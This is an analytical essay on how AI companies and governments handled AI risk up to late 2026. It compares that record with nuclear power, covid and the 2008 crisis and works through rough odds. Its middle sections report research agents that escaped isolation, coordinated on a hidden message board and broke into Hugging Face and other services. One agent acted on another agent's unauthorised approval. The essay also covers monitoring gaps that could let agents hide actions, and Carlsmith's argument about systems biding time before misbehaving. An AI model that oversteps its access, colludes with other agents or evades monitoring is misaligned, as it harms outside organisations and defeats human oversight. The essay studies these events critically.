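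Comparing spending on data centres with safety grants exaggerates the neglect of safety. Data centres are expensive and serve many purposes, including safety research, whereas most safety grants pay for salaries. It would be fairer to compare what each company spends on safety research and on making its models more capable, but companies rarely publish those figures. Computing power matters as much as salaries, because a researcher who can't run large models can't study them properly.

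### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI admitted that it had no way to control a superintelligent AI. It announced the Superalignment team, on which Aschenbrenner worked, to address the problem, and promised that over the following four years the effort would get 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far. In May 2024, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25.

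Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to the promised amount. Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips. The team did publish experiments on whether a weaker model could supervise a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. The sources spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike wrote publicly that "sometimes we were struggling for compute".

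The promise was also vague. One source said that the team never learned whether it meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. The promise covered only computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the team's share of the total would shrink as the company acquired more. If the team was due 5% of the original amount each year and the company's computing power doubled annually, the team's share would fall from 5% in the first year to about 0.6% in the fourth.

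Even so, OpenAI seems to have fallen short. According to Tech Brew, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker in 2026 that the team had received only 1% or 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. If that refers to the same total, it is less than half of what equal yearly instalments would have provided. It is consistent with the pledge only if most of the computing power was due in the fourth year, by which time the team no longer existed.

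Most of Kahn's sources thought the shortage had worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. One said the shortage had existed from the start. They agreed that Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough influence to argue for its share, so the company's public commitment on a matter it had called vital to civilisation apparently depended on his standing with his colleagues.

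Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that safety work had to keep up with each new model, and they emphasised rigorous testing of models in development. That is a reasonable view of where safety work belongs, but it doesn't explain why the company made the promise. When The New Yorker later asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, a company representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing."

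### Does few mean too few?

A headcount taken in May 2024 would have shown OpenAI losing a team of 25, even if some of them continued to work on safety in their new posts. In established industries, headcounts can miss safety work on a larger scale. In 2024 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission employed about 2,800 people to oversee 94 power reactors and other users of radioactive material in the United States, more than twice the 1,100 FTEs in the 2025 worldwide count of AI safety work. But most of the people who keep reactors safe work for power companies as operators, engineers and maintenance crews, and a list of nuclear safety organisations would leave out nearly all of them.

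AI still compares badly with nuclear power in two ways. The commission's inspectors can get a reactor shut down, whereas hardly anyone on the AI lists outside the European AI Office can order a company to do anything. The commission also recovers most of its budget through fees from the companies it regulates, so nuclear oversight doesn't depend on foundations choosing to fund it.

Large numbers don't guarantee good results either. The United States had the top score for pandemic preparedness and still handled covid badly. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a blog post from early 2026, judges AI safety by results instead. It gives its author's impression that, by several measures, models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. For example, developers still haven't fully solved the problem of people deliberately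 provoking models into misbehaving. The graphs illustrate intuitions, so this is one informed opinion, but its worrying conclusion doesn't depend on any assumption about how many researchers there ought to be.

Nobody knows how many safety researchers would be enough. When a reader compared the 2025 count with the number of people in climate-related jobs, the count's author replied by listing how many people had worked on other projects. Newton worked out the law of gravitation alone, about 2,000 researchers worked on the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine, about 3,000 worked on the Human Genome Project, and the Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people. The author concluded that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem.

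These figures came from ChatGPT, so they are only a rough guide. Most of the projects on the list are also famous because they succeeded. The list does include ITER, an international fusion experiment with about 2,000 engineers and scientists, which has yet to produce a fusion reaction after some twenty years. A commenter gave a better reason for wanting more people, arguing that having too few could be much worse than having too many. That holds whatever the right number is, as long as extra researchers do some good and their mistakes do little harm.

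Aschenbrenner saw hope in the small numbers. He wrote that the effort put into alignment by 2023 would not have been enough to build GPT-4, so the lack of a solution was almost no evidence that the problem couldn't be solved. He had a point, but his argument also means that nobody had shown the problem could be solved in time. The field's small size doesn't prove that the work is worthless, since poor incentives can keep people away from valuable research.

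### When AI systems do the research

AI systems can now do some work that would once have needed staff, and a count based on lists of safety organisations would miss it. A language model classified those 55,794 conference papers. A person spending two minutes on each title and abstract would have needed more than 1,800 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

The researchers found the boundary between safety and neighbouring subjects, such as making models truthful, to be fuzzy. They also wanted to score papers by their relevance to extinction risk, but found that language models did this poorly and that even people gave contradictory answers. Sorting papers is much easier than deciding which research matters. This fits the finding, cited by Narayanan and Kapoor, that AI agents could not yet do open-ended research.

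Suppose AI systems do nine tenths of the work on a safety project, but people must do the rest, such as choosing the question and checking the answer. Even if the AI systems worked instantly, the project would still take a tenth of the original time. If people had to do half the work, it would take half the time. The number of capable people would therefore still limit progress, and they would spend much of their time checking answers.

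Companies can use the same systems to make AI more capable. If safety research and the rest of AI research both become ten times faster, safety researchers are no further behind, but everyone else has a tenth of the time to respond. Legislatures and inspectors are unlikely to speed up as much.

Checking safety research may also become harder. Aschenbrenner gives the example of a business plan too complicated for any human to check. In a more worrying version, an AI system designs a far more advanced successor and claims to have worked out how to align it. A company in that position could have the equivalent of a million safety researchers and still not know whether any of them had solved the problem.

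## How have companies and governments handled AI risk so far?

By December 2026, companies and governments had made enough decisions about dangerous AI for outsiders to judge them. The four tests are harder to apply here than to covid or Chernobyl, because no AI catastrophe has happened and nobody can say how much it would take to prevent one. But in 2026 AI systems broke into other organisations' computers without anyone telling them to, so outsiders can check who noticed, how soon, and what they did next.

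### Warnings from the people who build it

In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction risk. It is hard to think of another industry whose leaders have said such a thing about their own product. Governments then asked a panel of experts to review the danger each year. The resulting *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about how much preparation might be needed. Governments commissioned this warning, whereas Rajan lacked a receptive audience for his.

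Somebody with power also has to believe a warning. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that President Donald Trump thought fears about AI were overblown, although lawmakers and the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic were by then calling for a slower pace. Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and that people who wanted it to were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". Sears found that leaders in his ten cases also treated a danger to everyone as a contest between countries.

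### Rules made in advance

Governments acted before any serious harm occurred, but then undid or postponed some of their measures. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies that trained the largest models to report the training to the government and share their safety test results. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. When his administration announced its own order on "super intelligence" in September 2026, the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Barnett forecast federal rules on deceptive models by 2035. That could still happen, but in the first three years federal policy has mostly moved away from regulation.

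The European Union has gone further. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the gravest risks. On 2 August 2026, three weeks after the best-known AI incident of the year, the European Commission gained the power to demand documents, test models itself and fine offenders up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. That summer the EU also postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The technical standards weren't ready, so companies would have struggled to comply on time. Those duties have little to do with the risk of losing control of AI, so for that risk the delay matters less than how firmly the Commission uses its new powers.

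Some American states have filled part of the gap. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. California has had a similar law since January 2026. But in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Mythos, to only a handful of trusted organisations, because criminals could have used it to find security flaws. This is a fair example of a company acting before harm occurs. The US government has also shown that it can act in advance when it sees a threat to national security. It barred Anthropic on 12 June from releasing Mythos to foreigners, then lifted the ban on 30 June, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The ban is weaker evidence that AI risk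 is being handled, because it lasted eighteen days and dealt with foreigners misusing the model rather than a model misbehaving on its own.

Companies have also made rules for themselves. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual kind as an "if-then" commitment. The company names a dangerous capability in advance and promises certain safeguards if a model ever has it. The company doesn't have to predict when the danger will arrive, but the promise is hardest to keep when it falls due, because the company then has a powerful new model and rivals close behind.

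In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its policy a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and judged that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

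Anthropic's reasoning makes sense for Anthropic, but every leading company can reason the same way. As in a stag hunt, each company needs assurance that the others will cooperate. The original pledges offered a little of that assurance, and each company that withdrew a pledge gave the others a better excuse to withdraw theirs.

### The Hugging Face breach

In the spring of 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It ran many copies as agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, and meant most of them to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how this isolation failed. On 12 May an agent left a note on a shared internal service, asking other agents for a missing file. Agents began using the service as a message board, and on 26 May one of them reached the internet through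 it.

In July OpenAI gave agents a very hard test of hacking skill. It had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of the problems may have no known solution. But the agents rarely gave up. They pooled their findings and divided up the work, and 93% of the problems they discussed on a message board were among those 198. They also began looking for answers outside the test. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers, copied a limited amount of private data, and obtained credentials for its messaging system.

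The agents gained nothing from the break-in. Most already had an answer to their problem, but they kept going because they had read that the test also checked how a solver found the answer. OpenAI's version had no such check. Some agents refused to take part, and one described the break-in as "clearly unethical". Another recognised that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but did so after a fellow agent posted an approval that it had no authority to give.

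An internal team at OpenAI had seen some of this weeks earlier, in late May, when it observed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 5 July, after heavy use by the agents had crashed the shared service, the security team closed some gaps and rebuilt it. The rebuild accidentally wiped the message board, which the people leading the repair didn't know existed. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had set up a new board. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, eight days after the break-in and three days after Hugging Face had publicly announced it. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

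OpenAI told the public within two days of understanding what had happened, but it took nearly eight weeks from the first internet access to understand it. The closest parallel in the nuclear record is the valve at Davis-Besse, where somebody in the industry also knew about the problem and the people who needed the warning never got it. A 72-hour reporting rule like New York's would have made little difference unless it had led somebody to treat the late May observation as an incident.

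OpenAI also had software that reads the reasoning such models write out as they work and flags misconduct. It ran this software on much of its training and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. The company found that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The version it had in July might have done worse, since OpenAI later improved the software with the benefit of hindsight. Even so, the omission resembles governments' failure to take inexpensive precautions in February 2020.

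OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Most of this account comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how people see the company, but much of it is unflattering. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published their own investigation of the agents' behaviour on the same day. The agents were after test answers and did little harm. The breach still counts as a warning shot because they got past their restraints and worked together on something nobody had asked for, which is how many accounts of losing control of AI begin.

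### Two pauses

OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July and later quarantined the model that had done most of the damage. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that for two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company had also paused because of early evidence that another model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. By then, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had acknowledged that its models had also hacked four other services, which it did not name.

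OpenAI also now monitors all training and testing in which its strongest models use tools. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. The company estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had also begun rewriting the Preparedness Framework, its main policy on dangerous capabilities. The largest training run was still on hold when OpenAI published its account of the breach on 26 August.

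At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, in which its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. A month later it announced that it had paused its riskier training for several weeks. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to control its pace, with outside evaluators working inside each company and coordination between rivals. Sam Altman agreed with him.

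On 20 September another OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to OpenAI as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so the pause must have started on 20 September. It looked like a response to a separate set of incidents on US government websites because the public heard about the pause on 25 September, hours after OpenAI had disclosed those incidents.

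The incidents on government websites happened in the summer. In one, agents found keys that developers use to retrieve data from the Department of Education. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet, though nobody had told them to. The agents do not seem to have obtained anything secret. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, thought agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into the Department of Education's website, but Condon noted that OpenAI had not confirmed this.

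At the end of September, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

Before resuming training, OpenAI assigned teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments. They succeeded by using previously unknown flaws, which the company then fixed. It concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That wording is honest, but it leaves open whether a persistent agent could find a harder route, and the agents in July had been extremely persistent.

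Outsiders have not confirmed that the repairs worked. On 22 October METR and Redwood described weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. The most serious case was Hugging Face.

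### How much credit do the pauses deserve?

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for about 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October. It paused in the middle of a race, at what it called great cost, and apparently without an order from any regulator. Institutions with much longer experience have done worse. TEPCO's managers had three years to act on their engineers' tsunami calculation and mostly commissioned research. The US Air Force kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air for seven years after the Goldsboro crash. OpenAI also became quicker to notice trouble. In July its alarm came nearly eight weeks after an agent first reached the internet, but in September it dated the escape and the start of the pause to the same day.

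A critic can accept all this and still find the record poor. Each training pause followed a containment failure, and the second failure came only a month after OpenAI had announced stronger controls. The company set its own conditions for restarting, judged for itself that it had met them, and did not tell the public about the 1 October restart until 23 October. By contrast, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the Peach Bottom plant, the owner could not decide on its own to reopen it. OpenAI's pauses also did not oblige any competitor to stop.

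OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of a test result, before any customer had used it. This is the best evidence against the charge that companies act only after a breach. Commercial motives may have helped, since a business doesn't want an agent that exceeds its authority, and Christiano expected this kind of incentive to drive much of the response to AI risk. But the incentive was weaker for the research model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to sell it.

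The pauses show that at least one leading company will stop expensive work once it recognises an emergency. That counts against the gloomiest forecasts and fits Martin's observation about covid, that people respond forcefully to an immediate danger. In July, though, the company was slow to recognise the emergency. Stopping within a day gives little protection if a company needs eight weeks to see a reason to, particularly when each new model can do more in that time.

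### A voluntary accord

On 29 September, six AI companies signed a safety accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it consisted of voluntary internal controls, voluntary audits and voluntary oversight by company boards. The accord had no published deadlines for the next two months.

On 3 December, the White House and the signatories of an AI accord agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The signatories are Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI. By 31 December, each is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will introduce controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and "will aim to" have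 an independent board committee review its compliance.

In early December, none of the deadlines had arrived, so it was too soon to tell whether the companies would keep their word. The accord reflects what happened in July, since one purpose of the controls is to make sure models don't "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". External auditors could also have caught a test running without its usual monitoring, if they had examined the research department as well as finished products.

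The accord seems to lack safeguards that INPO had. INPO sent engineers from rival companies to inspect each plant, and it had the backing of a regulator that could shut the plant down. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, who may hesitate to upset a client, and nobody is responsible for punishing a company that ignores the findings. The companies do have one of the motives that made INPO work, because a disaster at any of them could bring harsh regulation on all six.

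### Talks with China

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him as warning that neither side should have illusions about their differences.

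Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told an American television channel afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The agreement he described covers more than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But this is Bessent's account of a conversation, and the Chinese state news agency reported more generally that Xi wanted the two countries to make sure AI stays under human control.

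"Major" could mean almost anything, and neither side has explained how it would check on the other. A military can keep a person in the chain of command who approves whatever the system recommends. Inspectors had trouble telling a peaceful uranium plant from a military one, and they would find it even harder to tell from outside whether an officer had really made a decision.

At the same summit, Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI but accepted that the technology had some bad elements and needed care, Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reported. Days earlier, his government had tightened restrictions on China's access to AI technology. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported warmth between Trump and Xi and a promise of more cooperation on AI, but no major breakthrough.

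An alert channel is still worth having. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line years before they agreed to any limit on their arsenals. If an American AI agent broke into Chinese systems by accident, a quick explanation might keep Beijing from treating it as an attack. The channel would work only if the company responsible had noticed the break-in and told its government.

### Grades from outside

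The Future of Life Institute published its index on 7 July, four days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public information and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

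The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded nine companies, which did worst on existential safety, the category covering their plans for preventing AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. The highest grade in that category was a D+, and six companies got an F. The reviewers found some constructive attempts but judged the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate".

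There are reasons to discount these grades. The institute campaigns for slower AI development. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, which may have lowered their scores. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the framework didn't suit its approach of publishing models that anyone can download and modify. The panel's grade for existential safety also depends on how hard its members think the problem is, so someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor would give higher grades.

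The index may have been too generous, for a different reason. OpenAI received a C+ for risk assessment six weeks after its agents first reached the internet without permission. The reviewers couldn't have known this, since even the people leading OpenAI's security response had not grasped it. The Global Health Security Index had the same weakness, because it could score a country's plans and laboratories but not whether ministers would use them. METR and Redwood learned more by examining OpenAI's systems directly, but only because the company gave them access.

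### Who would take charge?

During the Hugging Face breach, the agents ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, so its staff could switch them off. Mengesha and colleagues ask governments to imagine a worse case in which an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers elsewhere. Somebody would have to detect it, and an agency would have to take responsibility and have the legal power to make the computers' owners shut it down. The paper proposes a way to find out in advance whether a government could do this.

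Most governments prepare by listing risks and ranking them by likelihood and impact. Britain's national assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and any risk judged less likely than once in 100,000 years. Nobody can estimate such odds for a new kind of AI failure, and forecasters disagree widely about when the necessary capabilities will arrive, so such rankings tend to omit the cases that matter most. Covid had already taken Britain by surprise in a similar way, after influenza topped its risk register from 2008 to 2020.

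Mengesha and colleagues examined what a government would have to be able to do about four dangers: loss of control, concentration of power, and the use of AI in biological and in cyber attacks. They collected scenarios for each danger that differed as much as possible, then listed 65 actions a government might need to take, such as containing a model that is already in use. For each scenario, they asked whether an action would apply, whether officials could carry it out in time, whether anything else could replace it, how well it would work, and what harm it might do to others.

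Only 13 of the 65 actions have been rated so far, with no more than two ratings for each, so the results are meant as illustrations. In most cases, the raters judged that a government could not act in time unless it had prepared. Biological and cyber attacks looked somewhat more manageable because agencies already deal with similar emergencies. Governments had much less to draw on for loss of control and concentration of power.

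Some scenarios involving loss of control needed 12 of the 13 actions, with no substitute for any of them. If a government had an independent 90% chance of carrying out each one, it would complete all 12 only about 28% of the time (0.9^12). An inspector who checked each preparation separately would find nothing alarming, even though the response as a whole would probably fail.

In the pilot, getting the right agencies working together and acting jointly with other countries were useful under nearly every strategy the researchers tried, so a government could start on those before deciding how likely a catastrophe is. But when the researchers counted only actions that would stop a crisis outright, mobilising agencies passed in 4% of scenarios, while containing models already in use passed in 32%. Coordination is easier to organise than containment, and a government that stopped there might be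 unable to turn a model off.

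## How far does the record carry over to AI, and what odds does it support?

No government has ever had to contain a runaway AI model, so any odds on how well it would go have to rest on evidence from other dangers. People often use that evidence to argue that institutions will adapt. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, take this seriously as an objection to predictions of catastrophe. Aviation, medicine, finance and nuclear energy all developed standards, regulators and professional habits for managing hazards, and AI could too. But they reply that this history shows only that institutions can improve, not that they will improve enough or in time.

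Institutions can get better every year and still fall behind. Suppose AI systems take on twice as much important work each year, while people's capacity to check it grows by half. After four years there is sixteen times as much work and about five times as much checking, so each unit of checking has to cover about three times as much work. Keeping pace doesn't guarantee safety either if the checking was inadequate to begin with. Sienicki and Sienicki admit that there is no agreed scale for measuring the work or the capacity to check it, so nobody can say how large the gap is.

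### How AI differs from the earlier dangers

The 2008 financial crisis is the closest match to AI, because private firms controlled the hazard and profited from it, and eminent experts disputed the warnings. It is a much poorer match in other ways.

| | Covid | 2008 crisis | Nuclear weapons | Nuclear power | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of harm | Weeks | Days, after years of build-up | Minutes | Hours to days | Unknown |
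| Chances to learn | Several waves | A crisis every few decades | Near-accidents | A few large accidents | Many, while failures stay small |
| Who controls the hazard | Nobody | Mostly private firms | Governments | Power companies and states | Mostly private firms |
| Who profits from it | Almost nobody | Lenders and investors | Weapons makers | Power companies | AI companies and their customers |
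| Warning | Clear in general | Disputed | Clear | Known to some engineers | Disputed |
| Could the hazard help the response? | No | No | Only by deterrence | No | Possibly |

How much people can learn from small failures depends on how quickly larger ones follow. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered AI systems that make plans, understand how power would help them succeed, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as hacking or research. He did not assume that such systems would succeed, because they would need money, computing power and somewhere to hide while people tried to stop them. He thought society might see failures of growing severity, such as systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure, and contain each one. Each failure could also lead companies to recall products and governments to pass laws. Carlsmith added that people have held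 back from technologies before, including nuclear weapons and human cloning.

This kind of correction takes time, and there will be less time if AI systems increasingly do the work of improving AI. It also requires people to notice the failures. Carlsmith pointed out that a system with long-term goals might behave well for years after release because misbehaving was not yet worth the risk of getting caught. The agents that broke into Hugging Face misbehaved much sooner, yet OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to understand what they were doing.

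Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, doubts that institutions can learn about AI as they learned about epidemics and reactor accidents. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents, and countries must report certain outbreaks to WHO within a fixed time. Officials developed these arrangements over decades of practice. AI incidents are harder to classify. For example, nobody has decided how serious it would be if a model copied itself onto outside computers but then failed to improve itself. If failures also become more severe and leave less time to react, learning by trial and error becomes too dangerous.

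The profit motive makes this worse. A company that slows down or pays for standby capacity bears the whole cost of helping society absorb shocks, while everyone shares the benefit. Mengesha adds that companies gain by staying vague about what they would do in a crisis, since a precise promise weakens their position with regulators and competitors. But unlike a virus, a privately owned AI system can be switched off by its owner, at least while it runs on the owner's computers.

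Disputes over a warning can make people less willing to pay for prevention. Mengesha cites experiments in which players pay into a common fund to prevent a disaster, and contributions collapse when nobody knows how much is enough. For example, suppose ten companies must together pay 100 to prevent a disaster that would cost each of them 50. If the other nine have paid 90, the last company will pay 10 to avoid losing 50. Now suppose the amount needed could equally well be anything from 50 to 150. Each extra unit then improves the odds by only one percentage point, which is worth half a unit to the company that pays it. No company wants to pay, although all ten would be better off if everyone did. AI companies are in a similar position because they don't know how much safety work is enough.

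Mengesha mainly complains that companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and include little about what happens afterwards. Even safeguards that work 99% of the time would probably fail at least once in a hundred independent tests. He proposes a public registry of scenarios in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would state in advance what they would do and when. They might also post bonds, forfeited if they failed to act. The registry would at least reveal conflicting plans. But a registered plan can still be bad, as Britain's influenza strategy was.

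Lastly, AI systems might help people do safety research and monitor other AI systems, though people would still need a way to check the work. None of the earlier dangers could be used this way, since a virus, for example, can't help anyone develop a vaccine against it.

### The valley argument

*Is There a Valley of Bad Civilizational Adequacy?*, written in early 2022, questions the assumption that a more competent society would handle AI better. As public policy becomes more rational, the expected future might at first get worse, because AI risk rises, and only later improve. The valley in the title is this possible dip.

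The argument concerns reforms that have nothing directly to do with AI, such as admitting more skilled immigrants, building cheaper and denser housing around San Francisco, and generating much more nuclear and renewable energy. It has four steps:

1. These reforms would speed up AI research by bringing talented people together, making experiments cheaper and creating more money to invest.
2. They would also speed up alignment research, but not by enough to make up for the lost time.
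3. The risk of an AI catastrophe outweighs everything else.
4. People who worry about AI should therefore not support the reforms, and should perhaps oppose them.

The second step is the doubtful one. If the reforms brought AGI forward from twenty years away to fifteen, alignment researchers would have to work a third faster to get as much done. That could happen if the reforms brought many more of them together. It is less likely with cheap energy, which mostly helps people who run very large experiments. The essay lists other objections. The effects might be too small to matter, AGI might arrive before new houses or power stations could make a difference, or economic stagnation might be more dangerous than faster AI. A society that got housing and energy right might also get AI right. The author found these objections underwhelming, but found the conclusion "very distasteful" and suspected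 that something was missing.

The pandemic gives the argument some support. The American government was very good at speeding up vaccines but poor at taking cheap precautions, so the two kinds of competence don't always come together. But only an extremely confident forecast could justify keeping houses scarce to delay AI slightly, particularly when large companies can pay for their own power stations. A commenter objected, more practically, that the people who build dangerous tools are not the people who worry about them, so the argument applies to few decisions that the worriers make. The argument does show that "more competent" is too vague a goal, because society needs its ability to control AI to grow faster than its ability to build it.

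### Who is left to keep the record?

Everyone who studies the history of nuclear weapons lives in a world that has avoided nuclear war since 1945. If a nuclear war had destroyed civilisation in 1962, few historians would be left to count it as a failure. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when some outcomes are more likely to be observed than others.

Suppose the risk of nuclear war was either 0.1% or 5% a year. The chance of getting through 81 years without one was then about 92% at the lower risk and 1.6% at the higher risk. A record without nuclear war would normally favour the lower risk by nearly sixty to one. But suppose there are many copies of each world, and a war leaves only 1% as many people to look back on it. About 61% of the people looking back in the higher-risk worlds would then see a record without nuclear war, compared with almost everyone in the lower-risk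 worlds. Seeing such a record would favour the lower risk by only about 1.6 to one.

This probably exaggerates the effect, because even a terrible nuclear war might leave far more survivors. If it left half as many people, the peaceful record would still favour the lower risk by about thirty to one. Philosophers also disagree about whether to make the correction at all. Some think it is cancelled out because our existence is evidence of a low risk, since safer worlds contain more people. Historians can avoid much of this dispute by studying near-accidents such as Goldsboro, where they can see directly how many safeguards failed.

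Survivorship bias hardly affects the record of Covid and the financial crisis, because nearly everyone survived to write about them. The public record may instead make institutions look worse than they are, because governments hold inquiries into disasters but almost never into successful efforts to prevent them.

### Eighty-one years without a nuclear war

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn a record into odds. If something has happened s times in n trials, the rule puts the chance that it happens next time at (s + 1)/(n + 2). It assumes that, before any evidence, every probability from 0 to 100% was equally likely. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since August 1945, so the rule puts the chance of one being used in the next year at (0 + 1)/(81 + 2), which is 1/83, or about 1.2%.

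The result is weak, partly because it depends on the starting assumption. Another common choice, which gives more weight to probabilities near 0 and 100%, yields 0.6% a year. The data are also consistent with quite different risks. At 3.6% a year, for example, 81 years without war would still happen about one time in twenty. And the rule treats every year as the same kind of trial, so 1962 counts the same as 1996, and neither the close calls nor the end of New START changes the estimate.

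Under Laplace's rule, the chance of nuclear war in the next 81 years is 81/163, or about 50%. Compounding 1.2% a year would give 63%, which is too high because each peaceful year lowers the estimate for the year after.

Applying the rule directly to AI would be even less useful. About four years have passed since the release of ChatGPT without an AI catastrophe, so the rule gives 1/6, or 17%, for the next year. Almost all of that number comes from the starting assumption. Counting from 1956, when AI research got its name, gives 1/72, or 1.4%.

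### Three cases or one?

The same rule can estimate how often institutions succeed. On a harsh reading, institutions failed to act before the harm in all three main histories (pandemics, financial crises and nuclear dangers). With no successes in three trials, the rule gives a 1/5, or 20%, chance of success next time.

But the three cases are correlated. They involve many of the same governments, and in each one officials got little credit for preventing a disaster that nobody would then see. Failures that share a cause are weaker evidence than independent ones. If every pair among n cases has a correlation of r, together they are worth about n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent cases. Three cases with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth about 1.5 independent ones. Putting 1.5 failures into Laplace's rule instead of three raises the estimated chance of success from 20% to 29%. If the three cases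 amount to only one, the estimate is 33%.

If officials neglected all three dangers because prevention goes unrewarded, and prevention goes unrewarded in AI too, that shared cause makes the record more relevant to AI, even though it leaves fewer separate pieces of evidence. Knowing why officials neglected a danger can be more useful for predicting how they will handle AI than having another example of neglect.

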